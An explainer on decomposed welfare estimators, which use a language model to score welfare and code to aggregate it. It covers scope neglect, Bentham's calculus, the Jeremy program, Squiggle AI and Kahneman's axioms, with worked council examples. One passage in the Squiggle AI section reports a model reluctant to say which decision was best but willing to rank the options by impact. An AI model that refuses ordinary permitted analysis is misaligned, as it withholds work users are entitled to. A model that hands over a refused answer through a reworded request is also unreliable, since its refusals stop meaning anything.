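# Decomposed welfare estimation with explicit arithmetic aggregation

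## What is a decomposed welfare estimator, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A decomposed welfare estimator is a computer system that compares actions by their effects on people's welfare. It splits a choice into small questions, gets a number for each from a learned model, and uses ordinary code to combine the numbers into a total for each action. The usual alternative is an *overall judgement*, in which a model takes a description of a whole option and returns one answer, without separate scores or any arithmetic outside the model.

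Suppose a town council can pay for only one of two things this month. It can repair the heating in a block of flats where 40 people would otherwise spend two cold weeks, or it can move some night roadworks to the daytime and spare 600 people three weeks of broken sleep. The repair has a 90% chance of working, and the contractor has an 80% chance of agreeing to the new hours. A council officer could paste this into a chatbot and ask which option is better. The answer may be sensible, but the officer cannot tell from it how much weight the 600 people had, or whether the answer would have been the same with 60.

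In the decomposed version, the officer's software asks narrower questions. How much better off is one resident, for one week, with heating than without? Suppose the model returns 6. For one sleeper and one quiet week it returns 0.5. Code does the rest (the figures are inventions for the sake of the example):

| Option | People | Weeks | Probability | Score per person per week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
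| Repair the heating | 40 | 2 | 0.9 | 6 | 432 |
| Move the roadworks | 600 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 720 |

The roadworks win, but with 300 sleepers they would lose by 360 to 432. A councillor who thinks 0.5 is too high for a week of better sleep can dispute that number and see how changing it affects the result.

The learned model is the *scorer*, and the code that multiplies and adds is the *aggregator*. A *welfare score* is a number for how much better or worse off one person is in one period than under the *baseline*, the course of events used for comparison. Here the baseline is the council doing nothing. A *person-period* is one person during one unit of time, so the heating repair covers 80 person-weeks and the roadworks 1,800. An *outcome* is one of the mutually exclusive ways things may turn out after an action. Each option above has two outcomes, success and failure, and failure leaves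 everyone at the baseline with a score of zero.

### The ideas behind the sum

Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers disagree about whether it consists of pleasure, getting what one wants, or a list of goods such as health and friendship. The design can work with any of these accounts, as long as a number can represent how much welfare a person has.

Act utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one, of all those open to the agent, that is likely to bring the greatest net good, counting everyone affected equally. In its most popular version, according to Anderson and Anderson (2011) in *Philosophical Concerns with Machine Ethics*, the good is pleasure and the bad is displeasure. Because outcomes are uncertain, the theory uses expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Sparing 600 people three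 bad weeks each, at 0.5 a week, is worth 900, so an 80% chance of doing so has an expected value of 720.

A total of this kind should be proportional to the quantities that go into it. *Scope sensitivity* is proportionality to the number of people, so doubling the number of people in the same position doubles the total. *Duration sensitivity* is proportionality to length of time, and *probability sensitivity* is proportionality to the chance that the effect occurs. Proportionality is a substantive moral claim, and someone who thinks that mild annoyances can never add up to a grave harm will reject it. Those who accept it still face a problem, because when a single question asks for the total directly, the answer often barely changes when the numbers in the question do.

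### Scope neglect

This insensitivity to number is called scope neglect. A well-known demonstration followed the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989. Exxon expected a damages claim based on surveys of what people would pay to prevent such harm, and it hired a group at the Research Triangle Institute to examine the method. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked shoppers at two malls in suburban Atlanta what they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil in which migratory waterfowl were dying. The number of birds the covers would save each year was given as 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 in three otherwise identical versions of the questionnaire. The mean answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three.

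Those means are imprecise, with about 285 answers per version and standard deviations of $132 to $187, but the imprecision is small compared with a hundredfold difference in the number of birds. In one of the statistical models that Desvousges and colleagues fitted to the data, the mean rose from $61 to $99, so a bird in the largest group was still worth only about a sixtieth as much as a bird in the smallest. In a companion survey on oil spills, people who named their own amount even offered more to reduce the effects of small spills alone than to reduce the effects of all spills, including small ones.

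Exxon had a financial stake in the result, although Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, later wrote that the company had no say in the choice of topics or the conduct of the work. The experiment also doesn't show why people answered as they did. Households have limited budgets, and people may name what feels like a decent contribution to a good cause, whatever its size. That would make the answers less irrational as donations but no better as measurements. A machine that used them to value birds would put 198,000 extra birds at eight dollars per respondent.

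Duration neglect is the corresponding failure for time: a judgement of an episode that takes little account of how long the episode lasted.

Language models learn from human text, so it would not be surprising if they showed something similar. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked nine chat models to rate how it would feel to win or lose sums between 20 pence and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. They fitted a curve in which the strength of feeling is proportional to the amount raised to some power, so a power of 1 would mean that doubling the sum doubles the feeling. When each sum came in a separate prompt, the power was between 0.01 and 0.37. A sum sixty times as large gets a rating about 4% stronger at the low end of that range and about four and a half times as strong at the high end.

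In the rest of the study, some models did respond to magnitude when the question took a different form. Two of them, gpt-5-nano and kimi-k2.5, also rated all the sums together in one prompt, and the power rose from roughly 0.2 to between 0.87 and 0.98. When the task was to choose between a gamble and a sure amount, five of the nine models took the gamble on at least 94% of the trials where it had the higher expected value. Money is also an imperfect stand-in for people. For a utilitarian, sixty people in equal pain are sixty times as bad as one, but £12 need not feel sixty times as good as 20 pence to the same person. The nine models also do not include the strongest of late 2026. The result is still suggestive for the design question, because rating one option by itself is a common form of overall judgement, and magnitude counted for least in that form.

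### From Bentham's list to Jeremy

Writing the factors down and doing the sum is an old remedy. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who gave utilitarianism its classical form, set out the procedure in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). The value of a pleasure or pain depends, on Bentham's account, on seven circumstances:

- intensity
- duration
- certainty
- propinquity, or how soon it comes
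- fecundity, the chance that more of the same kind will follow
- purity, the chance that the opposite kind will not follow
- extent, the number of people it reaches

To judge an act, an evaluator adds up the pleasures and the pains, including later ones, for each person whose interests it affects, and subtracts the total pain from the total pleasure. The evaluator then adds the results for all these people.

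Bentham meant this procedure as a standard to keep in view, and did not expect anyone to go through all of it before every moral judgement or vote on a law. The closer a judgement came to the full procedure, the more exact it would be. He also thought that people already reasoned this way about property. An estate is worth more to a buyer the longer they will have it, the surer they are of getting it and the sooner they will get it. Bentham noticed that this reasoning leaves out intensity, because the pleasure that land gives depends on what each owner does with it.

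Intensity has remained difficult to measure. Lander University's *The Hedonistic Calculus*, a set of teaching notes, turns Bentham's list into variables. Intensity times duration gives the magnitude of a pleasure, and magnitude times probability gives its expected value. The multiplication is trivial, but it is hard to put a number on a pleasure's intensity, and to do it so that one person's 5 means the same as another's.

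Two centuries after Bentham, a philosopher and two computer scientists wrote a program to do the sum and called it Jeremy. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe its inputs. The user types in an action and the name of a person it affects, and then picks the amount of pleasure or displeasure from five levels, running from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable". The program turns these into 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. The user also picks a likelihood from three levels, which become 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. After the user has done this for every person and every action, the program computes for each action

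total net pleasure = Σ (amount × likelihood), summed over the people it affects,

and displays the action with the highest total, or several if they tie. The fuller form of the algorithm has duration as a third factor, in days for instance, so that each person contributes intensity × duration × probability. The program as the 2006 article describes it had no field for duration.

Anderson and colleagues argued that an ideal version of such a program might follow the theory better than a person could. It would do the arithmetic strictly where people estimate, it could be impartial, and it could consider every possible action. Their argument depends mostly on a condition they added, that the machine has the same data a person would need. Jeremy's inputs were very coarse. A one-in-a-million disaster is entered as "not very likely" and counted as 0.2, 200,000 times too high. In the council's choice,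 with the heating as "very" and the quiet nights as "somewhat" pleasurable, the roadworks would come out ahead in Jeremy by 480 to 64, a much wider margin than in the table above. Jeremy's scale allows a ratio of only 2 to 1 between those two levels, whereas the invented scores had 12 to 1. The user would also have to make 640 entries.

The team moved on from Jeremy for a different reason. They wrote that most ethicists think the theory itself conflicts with intuition, since one could construct a case in which it permits killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes their next program, W.D., as a way to avoid a single absolute duty by following several. These are the philosopher W. D. Ross's *prima facie* duties, such as keeping promises, making amends and not causing harm, each of which a stronger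 duty can override on occasion. Ross offered only intuition for deciding which duty is stronger. The team instead used inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples, to derive a deciding principle from cases on which ethicists agree. They tried this on cases in which a doctor's patient refuses treatment. *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson) reports that the computer needed the correct answers to only 4 of the 18 possible types of case to find a rule that gave the right answer in the other 14.

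This dealt with the objection about rights, at least in a narrow medical setting. But unlike Jeremy, the medical program combined an effect's intensity, its duration and the number of people affected into one level for each duty, from −2 to +2. A severe harm to one patient and the same harm to a thousand would both be scored −2.

### Learned utility functions

None of these programs could read a description of a situation and work out how bad it was, so a person had to supply that judgement. Learned utility functions changed this. They are models trained on human judgements to take in a text and return a number for how good the situation it describes is.

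*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduced an early example, the utilitarianism task in ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples that tests what language models know about morality. Crowd workers wrote pairs of short scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they were for the person in them, from the standpoint of a typical person in the United States. Other workers ranked them again, and the researchers discarded sets with substantial disagreement, which left about 23,000 pairs. In one pair, learning on your birthday that you have cancer ranks as more pleasant than learning it on your wedding day. The model reads each scenario separately and outputs one number, and it passes if the more pleasant scenario gets the higher number.

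This method made it possible to estimate intensity from plain text, but it did not handle other factors, such as the number of people and duration, separately. The workers ranked scenarios for one person, so the training labels held no information about how to count additional people. Duration could affect the score only if the text mentioned it, and the size of the effect depended on what the model had learned from the examples.

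Scores of this kind are also unsuitable for adding across people. Hendrycks and colleagues trained on rankings partly because a utility function is unique only up to a positive affine transformation, so one can multiply every score by 3 and add 10 without changing anything that matters to one person's choices. A test of rankings constrains the scores even less, since any change that preserves their order will pass. But adding 10 to every score raises the total by 400 for the 40 residents in the cold flats and by 6,000 for the 600 people near the roadworks. Adding scores across people therefore requires a scale whose zero means "no different from the baseline" and whose unit is the same for everyone.

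The decomposed welfare estimator combines these two lines of work. It keeps Jeremy's sum, including duration, but replaces the person at the keyboard with a learned model. The model is given information about one person in one period and returns a welfare score relative to the baseline. In most designs it also supplies the probabilities, which need not come in three steps. The head count and the number of weeks go straight to the code, so the model cannot neglect them.

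Intensity still comes entirely from the scorer. If each question goes to the model in a separate prompt, the scorer is also working under the condition in which Marks and Vollberg found the flattest ratings, where even small amounts often drew a near-maximal response. Suppose the model had rated a week of broken sleep 5 instead of 0.5, close to the 6 for a week without heating. The council's totals would then have been 7,200 for the roadworks and 432 for the heating, even though the code was correct.

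## How does such a system work, step by step?

The council's table needed one multiplication per option, because each option helped one group of people for one stretch of time and failure changed nothing. Most choices affect several groups, for different lengths of time, and can turn out in more than one way. The formula for the total of an action *a* covers these cases too:

V(a) = Σₒ p(o | a) × [ Σᵢ Σₜ w(i) × d(t) × length(t) × u(i, t, o) ]

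The part in brackets is the change in welfare if outcome *o* occurs, added up over every person *i* and every period *t*. The aggregator multiplies that by the probability of the outcome and then adds up the outcomes. The symbols have these meanings:

- V(a) is the expected change in welfare from action *a*, compared with the baseline.
- p(o | a) is the probability of outcome *o* if someone takes action *a*. The probabilities for one action add up to 1.
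- u(i, t, o) is the welfare score of person *i*, per unit of time, during period *t* if outcome *o* occurs.
- length(t) is the length of period *t* in the same unit of time.
- d(t) is a discount factor, which sets how much welfare in period *t* counts compared with welfare now. A value of 1 for every period means no discounting.
- w(i) is the weight on person *i*'s welfare. It is 1 for everybody if everybody counts equally.

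Five of Bentham's seven circumstances appear directly in the formula: intensity is u, duration is length(t), certainty is p, propinquity is d, and extent is the sum over persons. Fecundity and purity have no symbol. Lander University's notes treat them as properties of the event rather than of the pleasure itself, and they enter the sum in roughly that way. If a pleasure today leads to pain next month, the sum includes next month as another period with its own negative score.

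### Listing what could happen

Suppose another council has to replace a water main under a shopping street. The contractor can dig at night, which disturbs 2,000 residents, or close the street by day, which costs 150 traders much of their custom. (The figures are again inventions.)

The first step is to set the baseline, which here is the street as it would be without any works. The new main will bring the same benefits under either plan, so the council can leave them out without changing the difference between the plans. Both totals will then be negative, and neither can be used to decide whether to replace the main at all. To decide that, the council would have to add "do nothing" to the list of actions and include the benefits of the new main.

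The next step, *enumeration*, lists the actions, outcomes, people and periods. A person can do it, or a language model can draft the list for a person to correct. The night works either take 30 days as planned or overrun to 60. The day closure takes 40 days, with a small chance of seriously delaying an ambulance.

The two outcomes of the closure are that an ambulance is seriously delayed and that no ambulance is seriously delayed. Traders lose business in both. "Traders lose business" and "an ambulance is delayed" should not be listed as the two outcomes, because both can happen at once.

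A period can be any stretch of time that one score can fairly describe. Thirty similar nights can be a single period of length 30. If someone's condition changes, the list needs more periods. *Using Claude AI to replicate decision models* (2026) describes a finer version from health economics, which uses the quality-adjusted life year (QALY) as its unit. One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one. Anthropic's model Claude writes a program that tracks the share of patients in each health state over time and calculates total costs and QALYs by matrix multiplication.

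Last, the system groups similar people. Scoring each resident on each day would take 180,000 answers for the night works alone: 60,000 for the outcome without an overrun and 120,000 for the outcome with one. With grouping, the scorer answers once for the residents and the code multiplies that answer by 2,000. The answer has to be the group's average, which may differ a good deal from a typical member's score.

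### Getting the scores and the probabilities

The scorer now needs a scale with fixed reference points, or anchors. The prompt might define 0 as a day no different from the baseline, −1 as a day with a heavy cold and −10 as a day of severe and constant pain. Suppose the scorer returns −0.5 for a resident's day of broken sleep, −4 for a trader's day of lost business and −8 for a day of serious disability after an ambulance arrives late.

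Anchors make the scores easier to challenge. For example, a resident might well deny that a day of poor takings is as bad as four heavy colds. The ratios between scores also have to be meaningful, since the code will treat one trader's day as exactly equal to eight residents' days. Marks and Vollberg got far more proportional ratings from two models when one prompt contained all the sums of money. That is some reason to have the scorer rate the resident, the trader and the patient in the same prompt, though the evidence is limited to two models and a question about money.

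The question and the code must also use the same unit of time, because multiplying a score per week by a number of days gives a total seven times too large.

The probabilities come from separate questions. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) gives a good reason to keep them apart from any recommendation. In that study, models chose an action in a medical case and also reported, from the same clinical evidence, the probability that the patient had the condition. The researchers needed the probability to interpret the choice, because different preferences can lead to the same choice if the beliefs also differ. A model may advise against the day closure because it rates a delayed ambulance as likely, or because it rates one as unlikely but terrible. The council would want to know which, because it could check the likelihood against the ambulance service's records.

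The code then checks that the probabilities for each action add up to 1. If the model gives 0.9 for finishing on time and 0.2 for an overrun, the code can divide both by 1.1, which yields about 0.82 and 0.18. Asking the model again is probably better, since the division hides the inconsistency.

### The program

In pseudocode the whole procedure is short. The comments on the right show who or what supplies each part.

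```
baseline = "no works take place"              # person
actions  = ["night works", "day closure"]     # person or model

for a in actions:
    outcomes = list_outcomes(a)               # model
    p = ask_probabilities(a, outcomes)        # model
    require sum(p) == 1                       # code
    V[a] = 0
    for o in outcomes:
        for g in groups_affected(o):          # model
            for t in periods(g, o):           # model
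                u = ask_score(g, t, o, baseline)      # model
                V[a] += p[o] * n[g] * w[g] * d[t] * length[t] * u   # code

report V                                      # code
report the value of each input at which the best action changes   # code
```

The only new symbol is n[g], the number of people in group *g*. Multiplying a term by n[g] replaces adding that same term once for each person in the group.

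The learned model handles the steps that require reading and judgement. DeLLMa, a research method for decisions under uncertainty, divides the work similarly. Head counts and durations should come from records where records exist. The weights w and the discount factors d are moral choices, and a person should set them openly before seeing the results. The rest is multiplication and addition, which the code does the same way every time. The total responds correctly to head counts, durations and probabilities only under some conditions, chiefly that the scores themselves don't change when those quantities do.

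### The two totals

The council sets every weight and discount factor to 1. The model estimates a 0.1 chance of an overrun and a 0.01 chance of a seriously delayed ambulance. If the delay happens, one person lives with a serious disability for 20 years, or 7,300 days.

| Plan and outcome | Probability | Who | People | Days | Score per day | Total if it happens | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
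| Night works, on time | 0.9 | Residents | 2,000 | 30 | −0.5 | −30,000 | −27,000 |
| Night works, overrun | 0.1 | Residents | 2,000 | 60 | −0.5 | −60,000 | −6,000 |
| Day closure, no serious delay | 0.99 | Traders | 150 | 40 | −4 | −24,000 | −23,760 |
| Day closure, ambulance delayed | 0.01 | Traders | 150 | 40 | −4 | −24,000 | −240 |
| Day closure, ambulance delayed | 0.01 | Patient | 1 | 7,300 | −8 | −58,400 | −584 |

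The night works come to −33,000 and the day closure to −24,584. The day closure does less harm, so it wins by 8,416.

People at the council meeting would argue about the ambulance delay, but it contributes 584 of the 24,584. Someone making an overall judgement can easily miss this, because a vivid and terrible possibility can distract them from the mundane losses of 150 people. They can also make the opposite mistake and ignore an unlikely harm altogether. In the table, the delay has one-hundredth of the weight it would have if it were certain.

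### Finding the inputs that matter

In the last step, the program changes each input in turn, holding the rest fixed, until the best action changes. This shows how much each input would have to change to alter the choice, which a total alone does not show.

| Input | Value used | Night works win if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Residents' score per day | −0.5 | milder than about −0.37 |
| Traders' score per day | −4 | worse than about −5.4 |
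| Number of residents | 2,000 | 1,489 or fewer |
| Number of traders | 150 | 203 or more |
| Chance of a delayed ambulance | 0.01 | above about 0.154 |
| Chance of an overrun | 0.1 | (no value is enough) |

The council does not need to worry about the overrun, because the night works would cost 30,000 even if they were certain to finish on time. The ambulance estimate would matter only if it were about fifteen times too low. Discounting also makes little difference: at 3% a year, with the first year counted in full, the ambulance's contribution falls from 584 to about 447.

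The residents' score is much more fragile. Suppose nine residents in ten sleep through most of the noise and would score −0.2 a day, while one in ten is a light sleeper who would score −3.2. The average is −0.5, as in the table. But if the prompt specifies "a typical resident", the scorer could reasonably return −0.2. The total harm from the night works would then be only 13,200, making them easily the better option. Scoring light sleepers as a separate group prevents this but requires one more question.

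Changing one input at a time can also make a result look more robust than it is. With the residents at −0.45 and the traders at −5, the night works win, 29,700 to 30,584, although neither change alone would have been enough. Programs that draw all the inputs at random from plausible ranges, thousands of times, catch combinations like this one.

Some tools already do this kind of reporting. *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem* describes language-model agents that look for weaknesses in the calculations of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Some agents propose objections and check the sources. Another runs code on GiveWell's spreadsheet to find which parameter an objection would affect and how much the result would change. These calculations replace loose remarks that a problem "could" cut cost-effectiveness by some percentage.

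Without such a report, a ranking can depend on a single guess and still look like a calculation. *Most impactful posts on Effective Altruism Forum* (2026) presents a script that ranks posts on a forum about doing the most good. Claude Opus 4.5 estimates each post's potential impact, its plausibility or feasibility, and its novelty, and the script uses these figures to calculate an expected value per character of text. In the category for AI agents and digital beings, the top post scored 1.34 trillion and the next one 3,455. Most of this gap came from potential impact, which Claude had put at 10²⁰ for the first post and 10¹² for the second, a hundred million times less. The plausibility and novelty figures contributed little.

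### Squiggle AI

The best-documented working system similar to this design is Squiggle AI, from the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit. A user enters a question, and a language model writes a program that estimates the answer, often as a cost-effectiveness figure. The program is written in Squiggle, which *Announcing Squiggle Hub* describes as a simple language for probabilistic estimation. An input can be a range instead of a single number. For example, when someone asked whether a ten-person nonprofit should pay for the messaging service Slack, the program used a range of 1 to 4 hours saved per user each month and estimated a return of about ten times the cost.

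The work goes through four steps:

1. Generation. The model writes a first version of the program, including some tests.
2. Bug fixing. The model repairs errors until the program runs.
3. Updating estimates. The model looks at the results and makes changes if a test fails or a figure looks suspicious.
4. Documentation. The model adds notes on the variables and tidies the code, and it sometimes adjusts values as well.

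The user decides how many times to repeat the last two steps. At launch, a full run cost 10 to 35 cents and usually took 20 seconds to three minutes. The resulting programs were typically 100 to 200 lines long.

One of QURI's examples compares giving $1 billion to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets, with spending it on restoring Notre Dame. The program's core calculation is 12 lines long. It estimated 8 million QALYs for the nets and 9,000 for the cathedral, or $125 per QALY against roughly $111,000. The cathedral's estimated benefits came from tourism, which many people would say is not the main reason to restore it. But the estimates differ by a factor of almost 900, so the missing benefits would have to be enormous to close the gap. A rough decomposition is most useful for questions like this, where large errors in most of the inputs wouldn't change the answer.

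In the pseudocode above, a person fixes the formula and the model only fills in numbers, but in Squiggle AI the model also writes the formula. It can therefore leave out a factor or multiply by the same one twice, and the code will compute the wrong result. Bug fixing catches only the errors that stop the program from running.

When the model revises a program in the third step because the result looks suspicious, it compares the total with its own implicit estimate of what the total should be. This will often catch real mistakes, but it may also bring back the overall judgement that the decomposition was supposed to replace.

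QURI warned that the tool's outputs were often highly overconfident, despite prompts cautioning against this. One of its examples put the social benefit of smoking for a teenager at $500 to $2,000 a year, which QURI called clearly overconfident. The outputs also often left out important considerations. Different runs on the same question often reached very different results, so QURI advised running two to four versions and adjusting them heavily. It told users not to trust the default ranges or the key assumptions. It had no quantitative measure of quality, partly because nobody knows the true cost-effectiveness of most things.

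The evidence that the tool is useful comes mostly from the experience of Ozzie Gooen, QURI's founder, who reported that building a model now took 10 to 30 minutes instead of two or three hours. In the months before the announcement, 30 people outside the team ran the tool 168 times. Gooen also noticed that Claude was sometimes very reluctant to say which of several decisions was best, but would immediately estimate the impact of each one and rank them. A decomposed system can thus get answers to questions that a model would refuse if asked directly, though whether this is desirable depends on why the model refuses.

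### What came after it

The first version of Squiggle AI used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. QURI later moved it to Claude Sonnet 3.7, which could write programs of about 500 lines, and then to three models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. In June 2026 Gooen announced, in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, that the institute would produce no new software or research. Gooen was leaving for a job in AI safety at Google DeepMind, and QURI would have no full-time staff. Squiggle Hub, the website where Squiggle AI runs, stays online and has enough money for at least four years of basic upkeep.

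Gooen named no successor, and said in the comments on the post that more powerful language models were changing the trade-offs around decision tools. People can now use a general-purpose model to help build a calculation for a single question, and several did so in 2026.

*Introducing Impact List* presents a website whose structure is close to the formula. It ranks 73 wealthy philanthropists by the expected effect of their donations, in QALYs. Where a donation changes the chance of some large event, the inputs are

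- the cost of changing that chance by one in a million
- the fraction of the population that the event would affect
- the welfare change per affected person per year
- the start and duration of the effect.

Code combines these with a discount rate, a time horizon and a population forecast. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that lowering the chance of the event by one in a million costs $1 million, and that in the event half of 8 billion people would each lose 0.5 QALYs a year for ten years. A $10 million donation would then lower the chance by ten in a million and be worth 200,000 QALYs. The site counts 80 QALYs as one life, so it would show 2,500 lives saved.

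Language models did most of the research behind the site's inputs, with some manual review by its maker. Users can change any input they disagree with, but they cannot see the prompts that produced the defaults. The maker thinks the biggest obstacle to the site's success is getting people to trust the estimates, and that the hidden prompts are part of this problem.

In July 2026, Ghenis estimated in *MacKenzie Scott's $26 billion, in QALYs* how much health Scott's donations had bought. Claude drafted the judgement inputs, such as how far to trust each type of evidence, and Ghenis reviewed them. Code calculated the total 100,000 times, drawing values from each input's range. Because the inputs were open, a second AI system could check the assumptions over several rounds, and it found errors, including a 2007 dollar figure that nobody had adjusted for inflation.

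A reader found the largest error. The program had used American costs for all health spending, including gifts to organisations that treat malaria in poor countries, where the same money buys far more health. Spending abroad was only about 5% of the total, but when Ghenis corrected the costs used for it, the median estimate rose from about 70,000 to about 205,000 QALYs.

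## What does the arithmetic guarantee, and on what conditions?

Sensitivity to scope, duration and probability follows from the formula in a line or two of algebra. The algebra holds the scores fixed, but in a working system a language model produces them from a description of the case, so most of the ways the guarantee can fail are outside the algebra.

### Three short proofs

The contribution of a group of people g, written C(g), is the sum of all the terms in V(a) that belong to its members.

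If each member of the group is replaced by k people with the same weight and scores as that member, every term in C(g) appears k times and the contribution becomes k × C(g). This property is called scope sensitivity. In the water-main example, the contribution from 2,000 residents under the night works is −33,000, and it would be −66,000 from 4,000 such residents. An action's total doubles only if every affected group doubles. Doubling only the traders changes the day closure's total from −24,584 to −48,584, which is slightly less than double because there is still only one patient.

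Discounting makes no difference here, because the copies live through the same periods as the originals. Unequal weights make no difference either if each copy keeps the original's weight. If the council gave people from outside the town half weight, 2,000 more of them would add 16,500 instead of 33,000. But a weight that depends on the size of the group can stop the total from growing with the number of people. For example, setting w to 1/n for everyone in a group of n turns the sum into an average, so the total is the same for 20 residents as for 20,000.

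Suppose a person with weight w has a constant score u for T days if outcome o occurs, and every discount factor is 1. The terms for those days add up to p(o) × w × u × T. If the state lasts k times as long, the sum is k times as large, whatever the weight.

Discounting breaks this proportionality. At 3% a year, with the first year counted in full, a constant state counts as follows:

| Years the state lasts | Years it counts for at 3% |
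|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 |
| 20 | 15.3 |
| 40 | 23.8 |
| 80 | 31.1 |
| Forever | 34.3 |

Increasing a disability's duration from 20 years to 40 multiplies the harm by 1.55 instead of 2. However long the disability lasts, it can't count for more than 34.3 years of that disability. A council may want this limit, but it should know that the limit makes its estimates less sensitive to duration.

The bracketed part of the formula, written B(o) here, is the change in everyone's welfare if outcome o occurs. The outcome contributes p(o) × B(o), so multiplying its probability by c multiplies its contribution by c. This holds for any weights and discount factors, because they are part of B(o).

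The probabilities still have to add up to 1, though, so if this one rises, the others must fall by the same total amount. If the chance of a delayed ambulance doubles to 0.02, that outcome's contribution goes from −824 to −1,648, and the contribution of the closure without a delay shrinks from −23,760 to −23,520. The total falls by 584, the patient's share of the extra 824, because the traders lose their custom in both outcomes.

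### Is an episode worth the sum of its moments?

The proof about duration shows how the formula treats time, but not whether an episode really is as good or bad as the sum of its moments. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) worked out the assumptions that conclusion requires.

They wanted a standard that did not depend on people's overall ratings, because duration had little effect on those ratings. In one study, patients having a colonoscopy reported their discomfort every minute and afterwards rated the total pain. The procedures lasted 23 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 13, but the correlation between length and rating was 0.03. The average of the discomfort at the worst moment and in the final moments had a correlation of 0.67 with the rating. In another study, people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. A separate trial repeated those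 60 seconds and added 30 more, during which the water warmed by one degree. When asked which trial to repeat, 22 of 32 people chose the longer one.

The theory starts from *instant utility*, how good or bad a moment feels, on a scale with a neutral point. An episode's profile is the record of its instant utility over time. Three axioms then constrain how to value whole profiles:

1. Joining a neutral stretch to an episode does not change its value.
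2. Raising instant utility at some moments never lowers the episode's value.
3. If an episode has two parts, replacing one part with a better one makes the whole better.

With a technical continuity condition, these hold if and only if the ranking of episodes follows the time integral of some non-decreasing transformation of instant utility that keeps neutral at zero. The integral is the continuous version of the sum over periods in V(a).

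The words "some transformation" leave open how severity should be scaled. If the right transformation squares severity, −4 becomes −16 and −8 becomes −64. Twice as many days would still count twice as much, so duration sensitivity would remain, but one day at −8 would equal four days at −4 instead of the two that the aggregator gives. To rule this out, Kahneman and colleagues add an axiom that raising instant utility by the same constant, for the same length of time, in two episodes never changes which is better. Together with the first two axioms, this means that episodes are ranked by the integral of instant utility itself.

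The estimator needs more than a ranking of episodes because it multiplies their values by probabilities. Taking the cube root of every episode's total would preserve the ranking, but a 10% chance of −1,000 would go from twice as bad as a certain −50 (−100 against −50) to much less bad (−1 against −3.7). An axiom in the paper's appendix rules out this kind of rescaling by requiring the value of two joined episodes to be the sum of their separate values. The estimator must separately assume that a 10% chance of a harm is a tenth as bad as the harm. Adding up different people's welfare requires a further moral assumption, since the theorem covers only one person's welfare over time.

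The set-up includes several conditions that are easy to miss. An hour at a given level counts the same whenever it happens, so the theorem doesn't apply if a council discounts later hours. The order of moments doesn't matter, so a life that improves gets the same value as one that declines through the same moments in reverse. The scale must also mean the same thing in every episode, a condition Kahneman and colleagues expected to fail in comparisons as distant as being a baby and being an adult.

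The most demanding condition is that each moment's score already includes the effects of everything before it. In the paper's example, whether a strenuous walk or a book makes for a better afternoon depends on whether the person spent the morning playing tennis or at a computer. Under the theorem, the score therefore measures how the afternoon feels given the morning, rather than the value of "a walk" in general.

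In the water main example, the forty-fifth night of noise therefore needs its own score if people are worn out by then. If nights 31 to 60 score −0.8 instead of −0.5, the overrun contributes −7,800 rather than −6,000. A scorer given only the description "one night of roadworks" cannot account for this fatigue.

A later reply, *Back to Kahneman*, casts doubt on whether many episodes meet the conditions. The measurement would have to capture every relevant aspect of each moment, and the episode would have to be fully independent of any other it might be combined with. This warning seems right for whole lives, but it is less worrying for thirty similar nights, where the likely interactions are few enough to list.

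Kahneman and colleagues also made a practical suggestion that anticipates the estimator. They wrote that asking people separately for the duration and average instant utility of past episodes could give better values for those episodes.

### What the scorer and its inputs have to get right

The proof of scope sensitivity assumes that u stays fixed as the number of people changes. If the scorer's prompt includes that number, the contribution becomes n × u(n), and the code controls only the first factor. Suppose the prompt changes from 2,000 residents to 4,000 and the score moves from −0.5 to −0.6. The harm then rises 2.4 times instead of doubling. If the score moves to −0.25 instead, perhaps because the model divides a fixed total among more people, the harm doesn't rise at all, which is scope neglect even though the multiplication is correct.

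Sending the head count only to the code does not always prevent this. If the scoring prompt includes the original description, a phrase like "town-wide disruption" still reveals the scale.

Sometimes the number of people affected should change the score for each person. A power cut is worse for each household if the whole town is dark, because the shops and cafés are shut too. The extra households are then not copies in the sense the proof requires, and the total should grow faster than the number of households. Tests for unwanted sensitivity to numbers work best with people who could not affect one another, such as patients in different countries.

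Counts and durations can be wrong before any scoring starts, even if every line of the program is correct. The 150 traders might be 150 shops, each with an owner and two staff. If the staff lose as much as the owners, 450 people are affected, well above the 203 at which the night works become the better plan. The 40 days might be working days. If the street stays shut at weekends as well, the traders lose 56 days of custom, the total loss from the day closure rises to 34,184, and the night works are again the better plan.

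A common unit matters only for comparisons between groups, such as residents and traders. Within one group, doubling the number of people doubles their contribution, whatever unit the scorer used. Kahneman and colleagues had some evidence that people share a scale for discomfort. An observer estimated the pain of 53 of the colonoscopy patients every minute, and the average of the observer's worst and final ratings correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later evaluations. But comparing one patient's pain with another's is easier than comparing lost sleep with lost income.

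The zero must also mark neutral welfare, or every extra person adds an error to the total along with their welfare. Kahneman and colleagues thought the neutral point was unusually stable, and compared it to temperature. If someone puts each hand in a pail of warm water, with the pails at different temperatures, both hands eventually feel neither hot nor cold. Different stimuli can therefore produce the same neutral feeling.

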